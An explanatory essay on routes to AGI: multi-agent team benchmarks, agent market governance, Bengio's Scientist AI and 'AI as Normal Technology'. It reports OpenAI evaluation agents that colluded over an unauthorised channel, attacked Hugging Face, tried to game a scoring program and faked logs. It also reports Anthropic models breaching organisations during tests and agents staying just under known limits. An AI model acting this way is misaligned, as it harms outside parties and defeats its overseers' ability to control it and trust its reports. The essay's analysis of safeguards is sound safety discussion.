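| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical work by typed commands | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
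| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

In finance, the share of tasks solved rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Debating teams did best on web searches (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). But even the best team in PlanCraft solved 39% fewer tasks than a single agent, and across all the tests the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. Some of the smaller differences mean little. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, each structure made only about 160 attempts, too few to distinguish 52.2% from 50.6%.

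Kim and colleagues looked at records of the agents' work to explain the contrast. In finance, a single agent tended to follow one lead after another without searching broadly enough. A team could give regulatory news, company filings and business operations to different agents to work on in parallel, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. When the number of steps is fixed, messages between agents leave fewer steps for the task. If three agents share 30 steps equally and each uses four on messages, each has six left. That may be enough for a separate line of research, but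 a 15-step plan would have to be split among all three, with each agent explaining the state of the game to the next.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. But the debating team still made a small gain on office tasks, where single agents already solved 62.9%, and the model explains only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. If the pattern holds, better AI models will make teams less useful for any given task, which counts against the patchwork hypothesis. People may respond, though, by giving AI harder tasks, on which a single agent again fails more than half the time.

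Almost all these results concern agents working without a user's involvement. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a test, its plan fixed in advance, in settings where the user can also act. It concludes that anyone who proposes a team of agents bears the burden of proof. That seems reasonable, because serving a user is partly sequential work, in which each reply can change what should happen next.

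None of this directly tests patchwork AGI. Each team in the main experiments had at most four agents, all running on the same model, so the experiments measured the value of dividing up work rather than combining different specialists. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results suggest that a network would gain general ability unevenly, starting in fields where work splits into separate parts.

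### The Hugging Face incident

Researchers told the agents in those experiments to cooperate, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents cooperated without being told to, during the cybersecurity evaluation that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most direct account of how they did it. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say otherwise.

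The agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart, but they began using a shared message board that nobody had authorised. More than half of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and at least one refused. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) describes a several-day effort to make that program accept false results.

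This is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without a human plan or an official marketplace, but much weaker evidence for patchwork AGI. The agents were capable general models, not narrow specialists that needed one another's skills, and one of them might have achieved the same result alone with more time. They also faced the same scoring program, so they had an obvious reason to share what they learned.

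The similarity of the agents may have made cooperation easier. Tomašev and colleagues say a group benefits from being made up of copies of a single model, because the copies are less likely to work against each other. This also helps when the group is doing something its developers forbade. Drexler thought varied AI systems would help prevent collusion, since they could check one another independently. Running many similar agents in an evaluation loses much of that protection.

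### Markets with rules for agents

Making each agent safe would not guarantee a safe network. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out, in discussing patchwork AGI, that agents that each obey their own rules can still do something unacceptable when they delegate and combine their work. For example, one agent might collect people's addresses and another their holiday dates, both for ordinary reasons, and a third could turn the results into a list of empty houses.

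Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to trade services in controlled markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on such markets, classifies them by whether somebody designed them and how freely they connect to the outside world. On the present path, agents would form an unplanned economy with few limits on outside connections. Tomašev and colleagues propose a designed one, in which agents reach outside data only through approved channels and people check important actions before they take effect. They acknowledge that agents must be able to affect the world to be useful, but any connection that allows this can also let harm out. People might also be unable to keep up with the actions that need checking.

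Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Agents created by other agents would need one too, so an owner couldn't escape a bad reputation by generating new accounts. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. If the bond is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is $200, so an agent that stood to gain $300 by cheating would still profit on average. Bonds therefore deter cheating only if detection is good or the deposit is very large.

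Audits would rely on a permanent record of actions and decisions in which any later change can be detected. The Hugging Face incident shows why agents must not be able to control this record. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. Even with good records, finding the cause of an incident takes time. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of serious incidents to establish whether copies of a model colluded and what in their training led to it, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

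Other measures would limit how fast harm can spread while people work out what is happening:

- automatic "circuit breakers" that slow or stop agents when activity rises suddenly, beginning with a few agents and extending to the whole market if necessary
- small charges on messages between agents, which make it expensive to flood a system with requests
- barriers between parts of the market, so that an agent allowed to run code can't directly ask another for sensitive data
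- limits on computing power for any agent or group whose abilities suddenly increase

A circuit breaker has to measure the right thing. In the Hugging Face incident, 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages over seven days. That is only about eight per agent per day, which would look like light traffic in a busy market, but it was alarming because there should have been no messages at all. Tomašev and colleagues also expect capable agents to keep their activity just below any limit they know about, and so recommend keeping some limits secret.

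They don't expect any one safeguard to be sufficient, so they would supplement the market with safety standards for individual agents, constant monitoring, and laws on liability and insurance. If four layers each independently stopped 90% of failures, one failure in 10,000 would get past all of them. If every layer relied on the same AI model to detect failures, they could all miss the same ones, and the figure might be closer to one in ten.

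Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe messages and payments between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. This would be an advantage only if the agents used the official channels, but in July agents created their own channels.

Owners might avoid those channels too. Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but buyers will pay extra only if they bear some of the cost when an agent causes harm, which depends partly on liability law. The system would also need a central body to run the register of identities and enforce the rules. A company, government or group of agents that captured this body could switch off the safeguards or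 use them against everyone else.

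## Scientist AI: a system that explains but does not act

Drexler wanted to make advanced AI safer by dividing its abilities among many services. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI models, would keep general intelligence in one system but give it no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and people would decide what to do with its answers.

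### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished AI systems by how much they do on their own. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for orders. An oracle could tell doctors which drug would probably work against a disease, while a genie could develop the drug when told to. A sovereign responsible for public health would choose which diseases to tackle and how. Amodei's geniuses, which take on tasks lasting weeks, are closest to genies, and Agent-5 in AI 2027 ends up resembling a sovereign.

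Scientist AI is an oracle, but that alone would not make it safe. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, point out that an oracle in a perfectly sealed computer still affects the world through its answers. If it wanted to escape, it might persuade its keepers to let it out. Bengio proposes training a system that never develops that desire.

### Theories first, then answers

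Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goals, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. They think an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only way to act would be to report probabilities.

Scientist AI has two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about what causes what. A theory gets more weight the simpler it is and the better it predicts the data. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories.

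Suppose a factory manager wants to know whether a new cleaning chemical will release a toxic gas. One theory, with 90% of the weight, puts the chance at 1%. Another, with 10% of the weight, puts it at 60%. The answer is their weighted average, 6.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%). Ordinary training can settle on a single theory that fits the data, and a system that had settled on the first would report only 1%.

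Most of the data would be human writing, which is full of lies and mistakes. Today's language models learn to continue a text as a person would, and Bengio and colleagues fear that they also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead treat a text as evidence that somebody wrote it. If a company writes that its product is safe, the system would have to weigh two possible causes, that the product is safe and that the company wants to sell it.

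Bengio and colleagues use the game of Go to explain why such a system could be very capable. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by practising on games generated from the rules. Similarly, a good world model could generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine, whose accuracy would then depend more on computing power than on the supply of human text. One weakness of the comparison is that the rules of Go are known, whereas Scientist AI would have to discover the rules of the world, and a wrong theory would produce wrong practice questions. When Bengio and colleagues made the proposal, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

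The argument that Scientist AI would have no goals is based on how it would learn. A system rewarded for making accurate forecasts over many years could do better by making the world more predictable. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of records, and developers would never adjust it based on what happened after people used its answers. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long-term plan hard to sustain.

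### The formal safety case

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this argument into mathematics. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with a safety check on its answers, its probability of causing a given serious harm would be above a set threshold. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

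Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors that fit the training data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

They expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan would need many false assurances of safety that all fit together. If a plan needed 30 of them, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of arising by accident, the chance of getting all 30 would be one in 10^30. But the errors might not be independent, because a predictor that had misunderstood one type of cyberattack could make all 30 for the same reason. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This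 claim is better supported, though still untested at scale.

The proof also covers less than "safe by design" might suggest. It leaves out misuse, scattered accidental errors, agents that people build around the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors. Nobody has yet written the complete procedure for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what, and the 2026 paper only lists the requirements such a procedure would have to meet.

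### Checking another AI's actions

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail, a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent wants to install a software patch. Scientist AI would first consider the plausible meanings of the safety rules, such as whether "serious harm" includes shutting down a hospital's booking system for an hour. It would then estimate the probability that the patch would break the rules under at least one plausible reading. If that probability were above a set limit, the guardrail would block the patch.

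Choosing the limit involves a trade-off. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions, and the guardrail's estimates are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 20% of the actions it rates at 20% would cause harm. It rates 9,000 actions at 0.1%, 800 at 2%, 150 at 20% and 50 at 80%. Of the 10,000 actions, 95 would cause harm.

| Block actions rated above | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
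|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 10 |
| 10% | 70 | 25 | 130 |
| 1% | 86 | 9 | 914 |

The 10% limit is the best of the three if one harmful action is as bad as five needless refusals, and the 1% limit is best if it is as bad as 100. So even a perfectly calibrated guardrail makes its users choose between safety and convenience. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which may be true of how the predictor learns.

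None of these limits would be strict enough when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If an agent took 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would have a 63% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.999^1000), even though every action would pass the 1% limit. For the worst harms, the guardrail would need a far lower limit or would have to judge whole plans rather than single actions.

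When several theories fit the evidence, averaging their predictions can also hide a danger if the correct theory has little weight. Always using the highest estimate of harm would be safe, but the guardrail would then block almost anything that one far-fetched theory predicted to be dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead multiply each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and use the estimate from the theory with the highest product. For the cleaning chemical, the products are 0.009 and 0.06, so the guardrail would use the second theory's estimate of 60%. A 10% limit would then block the chemical, although the average of 6.9% would have let it through. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data this cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk, provided that the true theory is among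 the candidates and the observations are independent samples.

Blocking an action can be risky too. A patch with a 3% chance of causing serious harm is the better choice if leaving the security hole open has a 5% chance of doing so. The 2026 version of the guardrail therefore compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a third option, deferring the decision, when the estimate is a range instead of a single number.

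A guardrail that is less intelligent than the agent might not understand what the agent is planning. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A guardrail for the most advanced agents could therefore cost about as much to train as the agents themselves.

### Research without a laboratory

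Scientist AI could propose experiments as well as theories. Suppose crops are dying, and a fungus and salty soil are equally likely explanations. Checking for yellow leaves would be useless if both theories predict them equally. Spraying a fungicide would be more informative if the plants have a 90% chance of recovering under the fungus theory and a 10% chance under the salt theory. If they recovered, the probability of a fungus would rise from 50% to 90%. Scientist AI would look for experiments like this one, which are likely to distinguish between the leading theories. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data for the next round.

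A Scientist AI could not run a laboratory by itself, because that involves ordering supplies, noticing that a freezer has failed and deciding which project to drop. It could not run a company either. It could estimate whether a higher price would increase profits, but somebody would have to think of the question, make the decision and deal with angry customers. An agent could do all of this without being asked each time.

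Whether Scientist AI would count as AGI again depends on the definition. It would not meet OpenAI's, which requires high autonomy, but Morris and colleagues could call it an AGI that works as a consultant. Its lack of memory, which is a safety feature, might count against it on their scale and would lower its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

### Would anyone choose it over an agent?

Holden Karnofsky, then a charity researcher, argued in the early 2010s that AGI should by default be a tool. He compared it to Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people want to reach their destination rather than get directions, so they would prefer a car that drives itself.

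Part of his argument is that waiting for human approval limits a system's speed. If approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. And since an agent can choose to only answer questions, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

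Recent progress supports him. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best score on a test of real software engineering problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024, and links such gains to rewarding models for taking actions that solve a problem. Bengio and colleagues can reply that choosing a good experiment doesn't require a goal in the outside world, as the fungicide example shows. But in their 2026 design, separate code that people can inspect does the searching and uses the tools. The more that code does, the more the whole system resembles an agent, and the safety proof covers only the predictor inside it.

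Branwen's last argument is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that can behave like a harmless tool won't necessarily do so. A hospital, for example, might reasonably prefer a less capable system it could trust.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is a better answer to the market objection. If a person needs ten minutes to approve each of an agent's 1,000 actions, the approvals take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. An automatic guardrail would remove most of that delay, so companies that sell agents would have a reason to buy one. But Scientist AI would then make agents more useful instead of replacing them.

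### Answers that change the world

A system with no goals can still affect what it predicts. Suppose that if Scientist AI forecasts a 5% chance that a bank will collapse, customers leave their money there and the chance really is 5%. If it forecasts a 90% chance, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance really is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish.

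Bengio and colleagues originally proposed asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This prevents it from choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts, but makes some answers less useful. For example, a motorway that would be jammed if nobody saw the forecast may not be jammed once drivers have read it and taken another road. In the 2026 design, the predictor instead estimates the effects of publishing each possible answer, and separate code uses rules that people wrote in advance to choose between the answers that would still hold once published. For the bank, the rule might be to choose the forecast that causes less harm. Such a rule seems sensible, but whoever writes it gains influence over what the public believes.

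### Turning an oracle into an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a simple loop. The user's program prompts Scientist AI to predict what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, takes that action, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. Although Scientist AI still has no goal of its own, the program now pursues one over many steps. If the goal is difficult, Scientist AI might correctly predict that a skilled agent would hide its plans or prevent people from interfering.

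This could happen without any bad intent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if a user asks a tool AI for the best plan, the AI itself is one of the most powerful resources the plan could use. The best plan might therefore be to let the AI act directly.

Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that refuses dangerous questions, supported by tight security and laws against misuse. These measures could work while one careful organisation controlled the system, but would offer little protection if somebody stole a copy, because the thief could remove the guardrail. A Scientist AI as capable as its designers hope would need at least as much protection from theft as a powerful agent does.

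### What LawZero had done by late 2026

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. In January 2026 he said he was now "very convinced" that AI without hidden goals was possible, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that by July LawZero had about 40 staff and was seeking money from the Canadian government, partly to pay for computing power. Its managers had not settled on a final product, but their immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models.

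In late November, LawZero's research page still described Scientist AI as something the organisation was building. It listed the original proposal, a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could often answer perfectly. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained and change its behaviour, which is a good reason to want a system with no motive to do so. But the experiment did not test whether Scientist AI would work.

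LawZero's first guardrail may lack the main advantage of the design. In 2025, LawZero planned to start by adapting an existing language model, because training a new kind of system from scratch would take longer. Such a model has already learned to imitate people, so it could have some of the same hidden drives as the agents it is supposed to check. Bengio hopes that early results will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full version on the scale of the leading models.

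## AI as a normal technology

Bengio wants a new kind of AI because he doubts that people can control agents cleverer than themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can stay in control of AI without a technical breakthrough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Both changed the economy profoundly, but over decades, and remained tools. They expect AI to follow a similar course. They call this the median outcome but don't give its probability.

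Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns what happens between an improvement in a model and a change in the economy, so they think it would hold however fast models improved. Interest in their essay surged in August 2025, when many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 underwhelming. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called the surge strange and suggested that some of their new supporters had misunderstood them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its author admits to wanting that too. This may explain why the essay is popular, but it doesn't affect whether the thesis is right.

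### From a method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits adoption into two stages, using programming as the example. The last column of the table below draws on the original essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | The argument doesn't depend on a limit here |
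| Applications | A code editor with built-in AI | Costly mistakes, knowledge that nobody has written down, private data |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn a product's risks |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | The structure of firms, social norms, laws |

Developers build applications slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess within hours, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which improves the software further. But this process has taken more than two decades, because developers have to keep each round safe.

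Mistakes can also stay hidden until people use a product. The American company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics for sepsis, so this input predicted sepsis very well in old records, but it didn't help a doctor who hadn't yet noticed anything.

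The number of people who use AI can make adoption look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI rarely, so it contributed to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Those ranges imply that people produce about a quarter more in an hour of work with AI than in an hour without it. At that rate, they would have to use AI in 40% of working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

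The main precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" is the long delay before electric power made factories more productive, which the economic historian Paul David studied. At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else in place. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around the production line. They also had to train and hire differently and give workers more autonomy, and each industry learned how to do this by trial and error.

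The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison but wants to give other episodes equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, while the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. So there is no standard delay before a productivity boom, and no standard payoff. The comparison with electricity is also limited because AI might be able to advise businesses on how to reorganize to use it, which an electric motor couldn't do.

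### Why AGI would not be a turning point

In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, partly because of the delays just described. They also think that any definition of AGI based on economic value sets a threshold that keeps moving, because automating a task makes it cheap.

Suppose AI can do tasks that account for 60% of the value of all paid work, and automation cuts the price of those tasks by 90%. If people keep buying the same amounts, then for every $100 of work before automation, the automated tasks are now worth $6 instead of $60, and the rest are still worth $40. AI's share of the value of paid work has fallen from 60% to 13% (6 ÷ 46), although it can do as much as before. People move to the remaining tasks or invent new ones. This process would stop if AI learned new tasks at least as fast as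 people did, as Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. A bank employee can be very clever and still be unable to approve a large loan alone, because the bank hasn't given her the authority. Likewise, people can take advice from a very capable AI system without giving it control of anything important.

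Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people are already close to the best possible performance on many tasks. They think there is little room for improvement in political forecasting and in persuading people to act against their own interests. If chance made elections only 80% predictable, for example, no forecaster could be right more often than that, so AI could beat an expert who is right 77% of the time by at most three percentage points.

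Judging by AI's results in 2026, mathematics clearly had far more room for AI to surpass human performance. So did finding security flaws in software, where Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say automated tools have been superhuman for years. The argument is therefore little reassurance about cybersecurity, one of the fields where a very capable AI could do the most damage.

### The work people would keep

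Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. People would specify what it should do, monitor it and check the results. Physical work changed in a similar way after the Industrial Revolution. Machines now do far more of it than people do, and people mostly operate the machines.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) describes many kinds of knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the middle layer, but the paper argues that better models alone will not automate the other two. If a programmer spends half her week working out what to build and making sure it works for the customer, even instant coding could only double her productivity. Her employer might then want half as many programmers or twice as much software.

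It isn't obvious why AI should stay in the middle of a job, between specifying the work and judging the result, since an agent can already interview a customer and propose a specification. The current evidence is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor, because Mollick's experiments suggest that the newest models still struggle to tell when work is good enough. Responsibility may be the part of these jobs that lasts longest, since a customer wants somebody to answer for the result.

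Supervision also takes time, and how much depends on how the AI fails. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks is as accurate as one that fails at random a tenth of the time. Staff can learn to do those tasks themselves with the first agent, but they would have to check all of the second agent's work.

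### Adoption, productivity and jobs

About 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025, and 22% did in July 2026. These figures come from a Census Bureau question and appear in two publications from August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. That pace is gradual, as the thesis predicts. But the share doesn't measure how heavily firms use AI, because a bakery with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a bank that uses agents for most of its programming.

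McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This resembles the early electric factories, whose owners saw little benefit from the new technology. However, the 37% figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so gains may have grown at firms that already had some. Competition may also force firms to pass their savings on to customers, who would then benefit without any rise in profits.

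Software offers the best evidence for the sandwich. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September article from MIT Sloan, describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. The gap between coding and releases suggests that writing code was not the main constraint. But releases can differ in quality, and firms write a lot of unreleased software for their own use.

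The overall labour market looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to say whether AI contributed to large layoffs. The programmer Simon Willison discusses the first full year of these filings, from more than 160 companies, as part of the evidence that AI isn't causing mass unemployment. But employers may not want to blame AI publicly, and the form can't record jobs they never filled.

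Those missing hires may matter most for young people. In an August update to their Stanford research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean 19% of these workers lost their jobs, and other changes in the same industries might explain part of it. If AI is the cause, the pattern fits the sandwich, because junior staff do much of the execution while senior staff decide and deliver. It is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of future work, since people usually learn to supervise a task by doing it first.

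None of these figures can be used to distinguish a normal technology from the early stages of the AI 2027 scenario, when unemployment barely rises even after a company has automated its research.

### Revenue that is growing unusually fast

Revenue is a better measure of how heavily people use AI than the share of firms using it, and it is growing much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put the figure at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source cited in Reuters' August report, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

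If both reports are right, the two companies take in about $135 billion a year. Even if all their customers were American, that would be less than half a percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, so AI could still be a normal technology at this size. But if revenue tripled in each of the next two years, it would exceed $1.2 trillion, or about 4% of the economy. So for AI to spread gradually, this growth has to slow soon.

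Revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. Some firms may be buying it because they fear falling behind, and may cut their spending if their profits don't rise. McKinsey's 37% figure has stayed flat, which makes that plausible, though customers have so far kept buying more.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow adoption does not protect against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. Thompson concludes that governments may need to stop firms from selling dangerous AI products. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

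Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting AI partly because restrictions would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is difficult to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would have to control those models too, and perhaps approve every release. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would keep expanding. They accept some milder measures, such as voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

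Kapoor and Narayanan cite cybersecurity as a precedent for defending against the misuse of AI. Programs called fuzzers find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, far more than a person could try. Attackers can get fuzzers freely, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for those defending hospitals, schools and power grids, including AI-assisted test attacks and rewards for people who report flaws. To guard against biological weapons, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

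These are sensible measures, but Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory of diffusion suggests that putting them in place will take a long time. If attackers get a new capability after six months and a hospital needs three years to replace its old software, the hospital is exposed for two and a half years. Delaying the attackers by another year would cut that to a year and a half. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that the American government isn't known for competence at the tasks resilience requires. On their account, even a short delay could be valuable if defenders used it well.

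### Agents outside their authorised scope

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment rather than development. Several incidents in 2026 count against this because they happened during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

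Slow adoption did not prevent the harm in these cases, because it happened before any customer was involved. The incidents also weaken the distinction between capability and power, because the agents were good enough at hacking to get into Hugging Face's systems without being given access.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that poor isolation is an ordinary engineering failure with ordinary remedies. People were also still able to intervene. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. But the company's own technical report on the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July shows that OpenAI did not discover its agents' likely role until 20 July. A week is a long time for a developer not to know what its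 agents have done, especially if supervising AI is to become the main human job.

### What they and the authors of AI 2027 agree on

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI 2027. According to the essay, it grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

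Much of the agreement depends on what they call "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Both also accept that if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor thus name an outcome that would prove them wrong, but they don't expect it, as the joint essay makes clear:

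| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon; people will still do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years | Median dates of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Thomas Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) |
| Where will it come from? | A slow process of feedback from the real world | AI that automates AI research |
| What do high benchmark scores mean? | Little about how easily AI could do the job | Some show how close AI research is to automation |
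| How can people control AI? | Alignment helps, but so do other controls | Other controls will fail against strong AGI, so alignment is essential |

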